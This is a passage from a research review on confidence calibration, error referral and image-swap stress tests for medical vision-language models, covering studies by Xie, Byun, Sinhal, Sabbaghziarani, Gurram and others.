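Xie and colleagues came closest to a clean before-and-after test on models that write text. They used GRPO to train every weight of two models, Qwen3-VL-2B (a general model) and MedGemma 1.5 4B, with three passes through 4,919 questions from SLAKE. The reward depended on correct answers and correct formatting, but not on the confidence figure that each reply had to include. They tested the models on 1,061 other SLAKE questions and on 4,584 questions from six collections not used in training. The figures after training are averages over three random seeds.

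| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, SLAKE | 44.3% | 63.9% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL, other six | 45.0% | 49.4% | 43.8% | 47.2% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| MedGemma 1.5, SLAKE | 47.8% | 67.7% | 43.0% | 22.9% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| MedGemma 1.5, other six | 49.4% | 58.6% | 37.1% | 28.6% | 0.59 | 0.50 |

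ECE improved in three of the four rows, but AUROC fell in all four, so the two metrics taken separately support opposite conclusions about whether training mostly helped.

The trained models had largely stopped varying their confidence. In one of the three training runs, Qwen3-VL stated 100% for 1,060 of the 1,061 SLAKE answers, and MedGemma stated it for all 1,061. When confidence is always 100%, ECE equals the error rate, and Qwen3-VL's were almost equal after training (35.9% and 36.1%). Its calibration on SLAKE improved because it got more answers right. If no group of its answers was underconfident, its average confidence before training was already about 98%, which left little room for an increase.

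A hospital using the MedGemma model from that run could not set a useful confidence threshold for referring answers to a radiologist. Even a rule that referred every answer below 100% confidence would refer none of the 1,061 answers, about 340 of which would be wrong.

Where training didn't improve accuracy, calibration could get worse. Qwen3-VL's ECE rose on three of the six new collections and fell on the other three. The largest rise, from 44.1% to 64.2%, was on multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, where accuracy dropped from 49.3% to 28.3%. Part of that drop may come from formatting, because the grader required the full text of the chosen option and the model had learned from SLAKE to give short answers. MedGemma's average ECE fell on all six.

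MedGemma's ECE is also less certain than it appears in the table. On SLAKE, its standard deviation across training runs was 10 points. The average ECE of 22.9% is well below the model's error rate of 32.3%, so the three trained copies can't all have stated 100% confidence on every answer.

Two design choices make the effect of training hard to measure exactly. Before training, Xie and colleagues calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible confidence figures. After training, they used the figure it wrote. The first method can produce many more distinct values, which helps in ranking answers, so some of the fall in AUROC may come from the change of method. The researchers also marked an answer wrong unless it matched the reference after minor tidying, allowing only a short list of equivalents. A base model that confidently gave a correct answer in different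 words would look overconfident, and training on SLAKE's vocabulary would appear to reduce that overconfidence.

### The same model with a different confidence score

The trained models still held information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Xie and colleagues recovered some of it by sampling eight more answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the original. On SLAKE, this agreement had an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3-VL and 0.74 for MedGemma, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for the models' stated confidence. On VQA-RAD, one of the new collections, agreement had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.74.

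After three passes through SLAKE, the models' sampled answers still varied, although training that rewards only correctness could eventually make them identical. Measuring confidence by agreement among the sampled answers would therefore have given a much more favourable result than using the models' stated confidence.

Xie and colleagues' own method, DualRead, estimates confidence without asking the model how sure it is. It leaves the trained model unchanged and runs each question through it again with the answer attached. One small network uses the model's internal signals from just before it starts to reply to predict whether the answer is right. A second makes the same prediction from the signals after the answer and the image features most similar to that answer. DualRead calibrates the two predictions separately and averages them on a log-odds scale.

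On SLAKE, DualRead's AUROC was 0.95 for both models and its ECE was below 4%. On the six new collections, its AUROC fell to 0.67 for Qwen3-VL and 0.65 for MedGemma. Its small networks were trained on SLAKE answers, so they struggled with unfamiliar material, as other calibration methods do. DualRead also needs access to a model's internal signals, which suppliers of commercial systems rarely provide.

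Xie and colleagues also trained both models with Damani and colleagues' squared-error penalty on stated confidence. The AUROC of stated confidence on SLAKE rose to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL and 0.77 for MedGemma, but was only about 0.6 on the new collections. In the run they examined in detail, each model used only two confidence values, 0% and 100%, so its stated confidence could not indicate moderate doubt.

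*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward calibrated confidence, and the model's confidence then tracked factual precision more closely. After training, precision was 0.47 for output with confidence of at least 6 out of 10 and 0.64 for output at 10 out of 10. For the base model, it stayed between 0.43 and 0.45. The trained model also gave the top score much less often, to 53 items compared with 1,379 before training.

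### Does confidence depend on the image?

A model can be confident because of the question alone. If most X-rays in its training data showed a normal heart, it could answer "no" to "Is the heart enlarged?" with high confidence regardless of the image. On a similar test, it would often be right, and its calibration might look good.

Xie and colleagues devised an image-swap test to check whether a model's confidence depends on visual evidence. They keep the question but replace the image with another real one for which the correct answer is different. They then select the cases where the model was right about the original image and wrong about the replacement. A model that bases its confidence on the image should be less confident about the replacement. Each case scores 1 if confidence falls, 0.5 if it stays the same and 0 if it rises, and the result is the average score. Using real images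 avoids a weakness of blank-image tests, where confidence may fall only because the input looks strange.

On SLAKE, each trained model had about 110 such cases and gave the same answer to both images in roughly 70% of them. Stated confidence scored 0.52 for Qwen3-VL and 0.50 for MedGemma, so it hardly responded to the swap. DualRead scored 0.78 and 0.82. It still scored 0.74 and 0.79 on just the cases where the answer stayed the same, so its lower confidence was not only a reaction to a different answer.

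The low scores for stated confidence add little to the AUROC results, because a model that always states 100% must score 0.5. The test is more informative when confidence varies, but it still covers only cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, and it cannot show whether the model looked at the correct part of the picture. The SLAKE cases come from about 60 original images, and several of the other collections repeat too few questions to give reliable results.

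### How the findings compare

The studies' results conflict mostly because their designs differ. Fine-tuning usually lowered ECE on material similar to the training data, mainly by raising accuracy, but this advantage shrank or disappeared on new material. Medical training itself had no consistent effect on overconfidence in these studies. The most consistent harm came from training that rewarded only correct answers, after which the models' stated confidence no longer varied enough to identify errors.

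| Study | What it compared | Model family | Source of confidence | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two medical and two general models, not matched | Text-writing | Stated figure | One medical model had the highest ECE and the other the lowest |
| Sinhal and colleagues | MedGemma and Gemma 3 | Text-writing | Stated figure | Medical model worse at ranking its answers, but not under every prompt |
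| Sharifdeen and colleagues | Medical and general pretraining, both with prompt tuning | CLIP-type | Match scores | Almost no difference in ECE on retina photographs |
| Sharifdeen and colleagues | The same models before and after prompt tuning | CLIP-type | Match scores | ECE mostly lower on familiar collections |
| Sharifdeen and colleagues | Familiar and new collections after prompt tuning | CLIP-type | Match scores | ECE higher on new collections |
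| Xie and colleagues | The same models before and after GRPO, on SLAKE | Text-writing | Probabilities before, stated figure after | ECE lower, AUROC worse |
| Xie and colleagues | The same models before and after GRPO, on six new collections | Text-writing | Probabilities before, stated figure after | ECE slightly higher for Qwen3-VL and lower for MedGemma, AUROC worse for both |

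## Experiments on correcting confidence and referring cases to a person

Developers can correct a model's confidence after training or change the training itself. Either way, a hospital still has to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a radiologist. Simple corrections after training sharply reduce calibration error but do little to help with that decision. All the experiments below used medical or everyday images, so they give no direct evidence about patent drawings.

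### General models are overconfident too

Byun and colleagues tested eight general-purpose VLMs on three medical VQA collections. The confidence figures below come from agreement between repeated answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 |
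| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 |

Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. These are general models, so an overconfident medical model may have inherited the problem from its base model.

Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model, accuracy and confidence both rose by about 9 points, so the gap between them did not change. In 15 comparisons between a model and the next size up, adaptive calibration error (ACE) fell in eight and rose in seven.

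Changing the prompt did not reliably help either. Asking the models to reason step by step made their sampled answers 20 to 50 times longer, with little or no benefit. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each helped most, but it only reduced ECE on open questions from 0.419 to 0.356.

### Platt scaling and its limit

Platt scaling learns two numbers, a and d, from cases with known answers. It then converts the model's original confidence c into a new one:

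p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·c + d)))

The number a stretches or compresses the differences between confidence scores, and d shifts them all up or down. For example, with a = 4 and d = −3, a confidence of 95% becomes 69%.

Byun and colleagues fitted the two numbers on some questions and tested them on others. For the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed ones. ACE on open questions fell less, from 0.418 to 0.100, so ECE may make the correction look more complete than it was. Running a model with the correction takes almost no extra computation.

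Platt scaling cannot improve AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Take three invented cases:

| Case | Answer | Original confidence | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 95% | 69% |
| B | Wrong | 90% | 65% |
| C | Right | 70% | 45% |

AUROC compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one. Confidence is higher for A than for B but lower for C than for B, so the AUROC is 0.5. Scaling changes neither ordering, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. A hospital that wanted to send one case to a radiologist would choose C, which has the lowest confidence, both before and after the correction, and would miss the error in B. The same limit applies to any adjustment that preserves the order.

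Temperature scaling, another common correction, has a further weakness when a model is usually wrong. The version for stated confidence divides the log-odds by a positive number T, which cannot lower confidence from above 50% to below it. Sinhal and colleagues applied it to MedGemma's classifications of bowel tissue, where the model was right 40.6% of the time but always stated at least 90% confidence on the cases used to fit T. The fitted T reached 200, the highest value they allowed, which reduces 90% confidence only to 50.3%, still above the model's 40.6% accuracy.

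Platt scaling can produce confidences below 50% because of the shift d. But MedGemma gave 96% of the images the same confidence, so Platt scaling would mostly replace one repeated figure with another. The new figure could match the model's average accuracy and still not help a pathologist find the errors.

A correction also has to work on cases from other sources. On everyday images, *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of CLIP-type models to 0.05 on both familiar and unfamiliar test sets. The medical evidence is less encouraging, since in MVC-Bench the best calibration method on one collection was often not the best on another.

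### Signals that can change the order

To move case B below case C, a correction needs information that the original confidence score does not contain. Byun and colleagues added a score h for how likely the model is to have invented its answer instead of basing it on the image:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·c + b·h + d)))

They calculated h by collecting ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy with the same clinical content. They grouped the answers by meaning, contrasted the two sets, and measured how widely the result was spread over different answers. A wide spread gives a high h, which lowers confidence because the fitted b was never positive.

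Suppose h is 0.1 for cases A and C and 0.8 for B, and b is −2. The confidence scores become 65% for A, 27% for B and 40% for C. Both right answers now rank above the wrong one, so the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1.

The real gains were much smaller, with AUROC rising by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models and by 7.3 points on open questions. Stated confidence on open questions gained the most (10.1 points), partly because it started low. Results on closed questions were mixed, and for two of the models the gap between their scores for "yes" and "no" was a better signal.

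The method gained most of its benefit from 10 to 25 labelled cases, and performance levelled off after 100 to 200. But it needs 20 extra answers to every question, although a hospital could generate them in parallel. It is also likely to miss mistakes that the model repeats. If a model misreads the same shadow as a tumour in all 20 answers, h will be low even though the diagnosis is wrong.

Sinhal and colleagues used only MedGemma's written answers to choose which cases to set aside. They gave the model each tissue image with five different prompts and set aside the images on which its answers disagreed most. Accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over every possible share set aside, was 12.3 points higher than with random selection on one collection and 10.6 points higher on another. A perfect ranking would have gained roughly 36 points. When the prompts differed only in wording, the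 gains were 10.0 and 5.4 points, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

### Building calibration into training

Basu and colleagues tried to prevent miscalibration during prompt tuning. Their method, CalibPrompt, uses eight images per category and adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss.

The matching term compares the average probability that the model gives each category with that category's share of the training labels. It first smooths the shares, moving them slightly towards one another, which Basu and colleagues say reflects the ambiguity of medical images. But smoothing has no effect when every category has the same number of images. With K categories, each share is 1/K, and for any smoothing strength α the formula gives

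(1 − α)/K + α(1 − 1/K)/(K − 1) = 1/K

Smoothing can therefore matter only in small training batches where some categories happen to appear more often than others. The matching term also allows overconfidence on individual images. A model could be 100% confident in its chosen category for every image and still satisfy the term perfectly, as long as it chose the categories in the right proportions.

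The separation term lowers the average similarity between the categories' text embeddings. Basu and colleagues added it because they had found greater overconfidence when those embeddings were close together.

The conference poster for *CalibPrompt* gives the following ECE figures for PLIP, a pathology version of CLIP, and for BioMedCLIP:

| Training loss | PLIP | BioMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 13.7% | 6.8% |
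| With the matching term | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| With both terms | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| With a rival penalty from 2024 | 2.8% | 5.9% |

Both terms helped, but the rival penalty did much better than the matching term on PLIP. An older method, MDCA, matches the averages without smoothing, and its PLIP results were identical to the matching term's on all four measures of calibration error. This suggests that the smoothing did little. The poster does not report AUROC, and the lower ECE alone does not show that confidence became more useful for finding errors.

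Developers can reward models that write text for stating confidence that matches the outcome, as the squared-error penalty described earlier does. Xie and colleagues warn that training answers and confidence together may interfere with learning the answers and push confidence towards 0% or 100%. Repeated training on the same questions could contribute to the push towards extremes. If a model learns to answer a training question correctly every time, 100% is the best confidence to state for that question. The model then gets little training in recognising cases where 70% would be right.

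If confidence scores clustered near 0% and 100%, a hospital could accept all the answers marked close to 100%, but it would have little room to set a stricter threshold if too many of them were wrong. Xie and colleagues' own method, DualRead, estimates confidence separately to avoid these problems.

*VL-Calibration*, by Xiao, Xu and Gan, separates a general-purpose model's confidence in its reading of an image from its confidence in its reasoning. A model might misread a shadow on an X-ray, or read it correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. A radiologist could not tell from a single confidence figure which step to check.

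Medical fine-tuning can also include a calibration objective from the start. Sinhal and colleagues cite work by Senoglu and colleagues, who fine-tuned MedGemma 4B in this way and substantially reduced its calibration error on medical VQA. This suggests that the training objective, and not just the use of medical data, affects whether a fine-tuned model is overconfident.

### Referring uncertain cases

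Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and the hospital sends the 300 with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. If 35 of the other 700 answers are wrong, the error rate on automated cases is 5%. The model's coverage, meaning the share of cases it handles alone, is 70%.

Whether the confidence score helped depends on how many errors the model made overall. If it was wrong on 100 of the 1,000 scans, referring 300 at random to the radiologist would leave about 70 errors among the other 700, or 10%. Choosing the 300 by confidence would have halved that rate, leaving 35 errors. The radiologist will also make mistakes, and an error rate of 5% on the referred scans would add 15, for a total of 50. The total could be higher, because the referred scans are likely to be harder than usual.

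If a trial finds 35 errors in 700 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be between 3.6% and 6.9%. Even with no errors, a trial would need at least 59 automated cases for the hospital to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. The 100 to 200 labelled cases that are enough to adjust confidence may therefore be too few to check a strict error limit, especially if the model handles only a small share of them.

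In *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) measured how many questions general VLMs could handle alone within a fixed error limit. They tested five models with seven ways of estimating confidence. Three methods relied on prompts, and four used probes, small networks that read the models' internal signals. They trained the probes only on everyday photographs.

| Collection | Model accuracy | Coverage with a perfect ranking, 20% error limit | Best actual coverage, 20% limit | Best actual coverage, 10% limit |
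|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (mainly radiology) | 60.9% | 76.1% | 34.6% | 12.1% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many specialties) | 47.2% | 59.0% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 39.5% | 49.4% | 1.3% | 0% |

Accuracy sets the maximum coverage. A perfect ranking would put all the right answers first, and the hospital could then accept wrong ones until they made up 20% of the accepted answers. On SLAKE, where accuracy was 60.9%, the maximum is 60.9 / 0.8, or 76.1%. Actual confidence scores reached less than half of the maximum on SLAKE and almost none of it on pathology, where the models were least accurate.

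Good average calibration did not lead to more automation. P(True), one of the prompt-based methods, uses the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. On GMAI-MMBench, temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.32 to about the probes' level, but its coverage stayed at essentially zero because scaling did not change which answers ranked highest. P(True) had given more than 80% confidence to 41% to 45% of the wrong answers in each collection. For BICR, the probe with the best coverage on SLAKE and GMAI-MMBench, the figure was 1% to 4%. BICR's training penalises confidence that stays high when a blank image replaces the real one.

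Coverage also depends on the question. On SLAKE, the models could handle every question about the type of scan but none about whether it showed an abnormality. They were right on 83% of scan-type questions, so accepting every answer met the 20% error limit without using confidence. Having a model tell a CT from an MRI would save a radiologist little time.

These coverage figures come from the best possible threshold on each collection, but a hospital has to choose its threshold in advance. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) report that a version of the study used nine confidence methods and thresholds chosen on separate cases. Sinhal and colleagues report that the best method in that version could automate only about a quarter of radiology cases at the 20% limit. Even that limit would allow one in five automated answers to be wrong, too many for most diagnoses.

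Some systems combine calibration and referral. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues describe a VLM that Dhinagar and colleagues fine-tuned to classify three-dimensional brain MRI scans. It declines to answer when its calibrated token probability is low. *ConfTriage* (2026) applies Platt scaling to models' probabilities that a lung nodule is malignant, then tries a range of referral thresholds. Scaling can make a threshold easier to interpret, since about nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be right. But a hospital that always refers the least certain 30% of cases would send the same ones to a radiologist with or without scaling.

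When a model is in doubt, asking for clarification is sometimes better than referring the case to a specialist. Clarification would suit a question such as "Is the left side affected?" because only the person who asked it can say which side they meant. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* adds the option of asking for clarification, and tests four medical VLMs with damaged images, altered text and images that do not match the text.

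### When the patients change

A referral rule that works for one group of patients can fail for another. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues gave eight VLMs individual brain MRI slices and asked whether each showed a tumour or gross abnormality. They used 1,206 slices from 150 patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers.

On the patients' slices, no threshold on any model's stated confidence could keep errors to 5%, even though the researchers searched for thresholds after seeing which answers were right. At a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could handle 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could handle more than 2.5%.

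The eight models included MedGemma 4B and its base model, Gemma 3 4B. Medical training raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 54.6% to 61.9%, but it did not produce a useful signal for deciding which cases to refer to a person. MedGemma's average stated confidence was 95%, yet it missed more than half of the slices with annotated lesions.

Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended mainly on which answer it gave. Its average was about 97% for "yes" and 90.5% for "no", whether or not the answer was right. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues express the consequence with a formula for the covariance between confidence c and correctness z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

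Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + differences within each answer

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidence for "yes" and "no". PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. For Gemma-4-12B, μ₁ − μ₀ is positive in both groups, so the sign of the main term depends on whether PPV or NPV is larger.

Based on the model's reported sensitivity and specificity, about 83% of its "yes" answers and 44% of its "no" answers were right among the patients. High confidence was therefore associated with correct answers. Among the healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right, so PPV − NPV was −1. The correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. A rule that accepted only the most confident answers would have tended to select the false alarms.

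For the patients, a hospital would have done better to ignore this model's confidence and accept every "yes". That would have covered about 52% of the slices with an error rate of about 17%. No confidence threshold covered as many slices while keeping the error rate within a 20% limit.

Testing only on healthy people could also make a poor model look safe. InternVL2.5-8B was right on 95.7% of the volunteers' slices, so it met the 5% limit without referring anything. But it missed 58% of the patients' slices with annotated lesions.

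The skull had been removed from the patients' images but not from the volunteers', which may have affected the answers. The patients' labels also included scars and cavities left by treatment, which a model might reasonably not call a tumour or gross abnormality. These problems make the exact error rates less certain, but they would not stop the correlation from reversing in a group where every "yes" is wrong.

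### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The usual version needs a list of candidate answers, so it suits CLIP-type classifiers and multiple-choice questions better than free text.

The hospital collects n labelled cases that were not used in training. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It chooses an acceptable miss rate α and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the set includes every label whose probability is at least 1 minus the cut-off.

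With 99 labelled cases and a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For the hazy X-ray, a model might give 50% to effusion, 45% to collapse and 5% to infection. The set would then contain both effusion and collapse, which keeps the ambiguity visible. A clear image might produce only one diagnosis, and the hospital could send every case with more than one to a radiologist.

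The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but bad calibration tends to produce longer sets, which leave more work for the radiologist.

However, the 90% is an average over all cases and may not hold for the automated ones alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images have one diagnosis in their sets and 400 have two. If every two-diagnosis set contains the right answer, all 100 permitted misses could fall among the 600 automated cases. Their error rate would then be 16.7%, even though 90% of all the sets contained the right answer. A hospital that wants to limit errors in automated cases has to test that rate directly.

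The guarantee also assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of arrival would have been equally likely. Random cases from the same stable population meet this condition, but distribution shift breaks it. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of healthy people and 45% of people with a disease. If 10% of people have the disease, overall coverage is

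0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

If the hospital then uses the system in a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, coverage falls to 70%, even though the model performs exactly as before on patients with the disease and on those without it.

Setting a separate cut-off for each diagnosis would protect against this change if images of each disease still looked the same. It requires enough labelled cases of every disease, which are hard to collect for rare ones. A new scanner could change the images and invalidate these cut-offs too, so the hospital would need new labelled cases from that scanner to restore the guarantee.

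## Stress tests: errors that ordinary test scores miss

A model can score well on a medical test without relying much on the images, because a question's wording often hints at the answer. Stress tests change one thing, such as the image or the wording of a finding, and record what happens to the answers. Only a few of them compare a fine-tuned model with its own base model, so they give clearer evidence of how medical VLMs fail than of whether fine-tuning made the failures worse.

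### Missing and swapped images

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested four related models on the same 400 questions from four medical VQA collections. Each question came with the real image, a plain grey image, the real image cut into squares and shuffled, or no image. The base model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two others were versions of it trained with GRPO on about 23,000 medical questions, either text-only or with images. The fourth, CORAL, was the paper's own fine-tuned version.

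| Model | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| GRPO on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| GRPO on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The base model lost 22 points of accuracy when it had no image, while the model trained on image questions lost only 4. Zafar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen a model's reliance on text. The grey-image test gives weaker support for that conclusion, because every model lost between 11 and 13 points when a grey image replaced the real one. Training seems to have changed how the models respond without an image more than how much they use one. The base model may sometimes have declined to answer without an image, which would count as an error, while a model rewarded only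 for correct answers learns to guess. If so, part of the apparent gain in no-image accuracy comes from guessing when it would have been sensible to decline.

CORAL's training gave one point for a correct answer and another half point if the answer changed when a similar image with a different correct answer replaced the original. Its accuracy on real images rose by about 7 points, although some of the test collections had also supplied training data. Zafar and colleagues also report that "visual hallucination" fell from 14% to 6%. Their measure counts questions that a model gets wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one, rather than invented findings, so it can fall just because a model changes its answers less often. CORAL gave the same answer with the real and shuffled images on 70% of questions, compared with 52% for the base model, the opposite of what its training was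 meant to achieve.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which kept 2,548 yes-or-no questions fixed and swapped in chest X-rays from other patients. A correct answer about pneumonia, for example, should stay the same if both patients have it and change if only one does. The last two columns show how many of each system's correct answers changed.

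| System | Accuracy | Changed when the finding's status was the same | Changed when its status was the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal system | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B (general) | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (general) | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B (general) | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
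| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the last two columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays. A model that ignores the image therefore scores zero, however often it answers yes.

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. MedGemma 1.5, a much newer medical model, did not. Its answers followed the swapped images about as closely as those of Gemma-4-26B, a general model with more than six times as many weights, though MedGemma was less accurate. Medical training therefore neither guarantees that a model uses the image nor prevents it from doing so. The test did not compare either medical model with its own base model, so it can't show what the training changed.

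The text-only version of MedGemma-27B scored higher than two of the systems that received images. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B. Its advantage came from answering "yes" to over 90% of questions about findings. On questions that required the image, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B and 57.4% for MedGemma 1.5.

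Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B declined 1,599 of 1,852 questions about findings, nearly always because the picture showed no chest. MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B answered "no" whenever they answered, which a doctor could mistake for a normal result. A hospital could prevent most such errors by using software to check that each file contains the right kind of image. A mix-up between two patients' X-rays is rarer than a missing file but harder to catch, because both images look valid. Someone could also add text or marks to an image to change a model's answer.

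Masking part of an image is a weaker test than swapping it. When the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding was blacked out, MedGemma 1.5 changed 33.5% of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL-32B changed 17.5%. Two radiologists who read 100 masked X-rays changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers, so low rates are not unique to the models. Correct answers can survive masking because a finding can leave signs outside the marked area, and many of the marks were imprecise. The radiologists were still clearly more accurate on a balanced set of 200 cases, scoring 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

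A model's confidence is a poor indicator of a missing or swapped image. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven general and medical VLMs on yes-or-no questions. With the original images, average accuracy was 76% and average confidence was 87%. With another patient's image, accuracy fell to 56% but confidence rose to 90%. With a black image or no image, confidence was still about 79%.

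Wu and colleagues call this failure "stable wrongness", but their averages are stronger evidence that the models' confidence was unjustified than that their answers were stable. The models repeated their original answers in 57% to 62% of cases. Given how often the models said yes, unrelated answers would have matched about half the time.

Their remedy uses this sensitivity by comparing the model's support for its answer on the real image with its support when the image is missing, black, noisy or blurred. A small classifier then estimates the risk of error. Its average AUROC for finding errors was 0.74, compared with 0.62 for P(True), the prompt-based method described earlier. At a 5% error limit, the method could automate 32% of answers instead of 21%. It needs four extra runs per question, plus labelled cases to train the classifier. Its gains for MedGemma on two collections were small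 enough to be due to chance.

### Invented and missed findings

A swap replaces the whole image, so a model may be reacting to something other than the finding. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, had software paint over only the lesion. In a control image, the software painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The main score is the evidence sensitivity gap:

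gap = P(absent or refer, lesion erased) − P(absent or refer, other patch erased)

A model that always says "absent" gets zero, because it reacts to both edits in the same way.

Nine recent general models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, detected 83% to 89% of real lesions but also reported 41% to 62% of erased lesions as present. Their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Gurram's own model, MedScope-4B, was fine-tuned from the general model Qwen3.5-4B on automatically edited images. It reported 9.6% of erased lesions as present and had a gap of 0.76.

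Some of these claims may have been reasonable. Two trainee physicians who did not know which images had been edited still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so the software often left signs of disease behind. The colonoscopy images give stronger evidence because the physicians' readings indicated that the erasures had worked. There, the general models still reported 45% of the erased polyps as present, compared with 1% for MedScope.

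Gurram then tried 12 other training methods or system designs and 270 rules for deciding when to answer. Whenever one appeared to help, it was because the system said "absent" or referred the case more often. None made the system better at telling an erased lesion from an intact one when the images came from unfamiliar editing software. Even before fine-tuning, the base model's internal signals separated the two kinds of image almost as well as MedScope's did (AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 for the base model and 0.85 to 0.90 for MedScope). Fine-tuning may therefore have mainly changed how the model turned visual information into an answer.

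Erasing lesions from images is an artificial test, but doctors often ask about findings that turn out to be absent. A model that treats the question "Is there a polyp?" as evidence of one would fail in ordinary use.

Written reports allow more kinds of error than yes-or-no answers. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether VLMs could catch false statements in reports by asking whether each of 696 sentences described the X-ray. Researchers had inserted an error in 576 of them. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B were about 29 points more accurate than the text-only model, but their balanced accuracy, which gives true and false sentences equal weight, was less than 1 point higher, a difference that could be due to chance. With errors in 83% of the sentences, a model could reach high accuracy by usually answering "no". The accuracy gain is therefore poor evidence that either VLM could safely check another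 system's report, where most sentences might be right.

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes CLEAR, a method that checks a report one phrase at a time. It locates the part of the image behind each phrase, disrupts that part and asks the same question again. If the model repeats the claim, the claim may not have come from the image. This is only a clue, because the radiologists often still answered correctly when the marked area of an X-ray was hidden. CLEAR also checks only phrases that the model wrote, so it can't find something the report left out.

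### Left and right

Many questions about scans depend on position, and mistaking one side for the other can lead to surgery on the wrong part of the body. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on abdominal CT slices that had been randomly rotated and flipped, asking where one organ was in relation to another. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and Janus Pro each answered correctly about half the time, no better than guessing.

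GPT-4o's answers to the left-right questions matched the image in 50.6% of cases but normal human anatomy in 75.7%. When the researchers labelled the organs with letters and left their names out of the questions, its accuracy on relative position rose above 85%. GPT-4o could compare positions in an image, but naming the organs led it to answer from knowledge of where they usually are.

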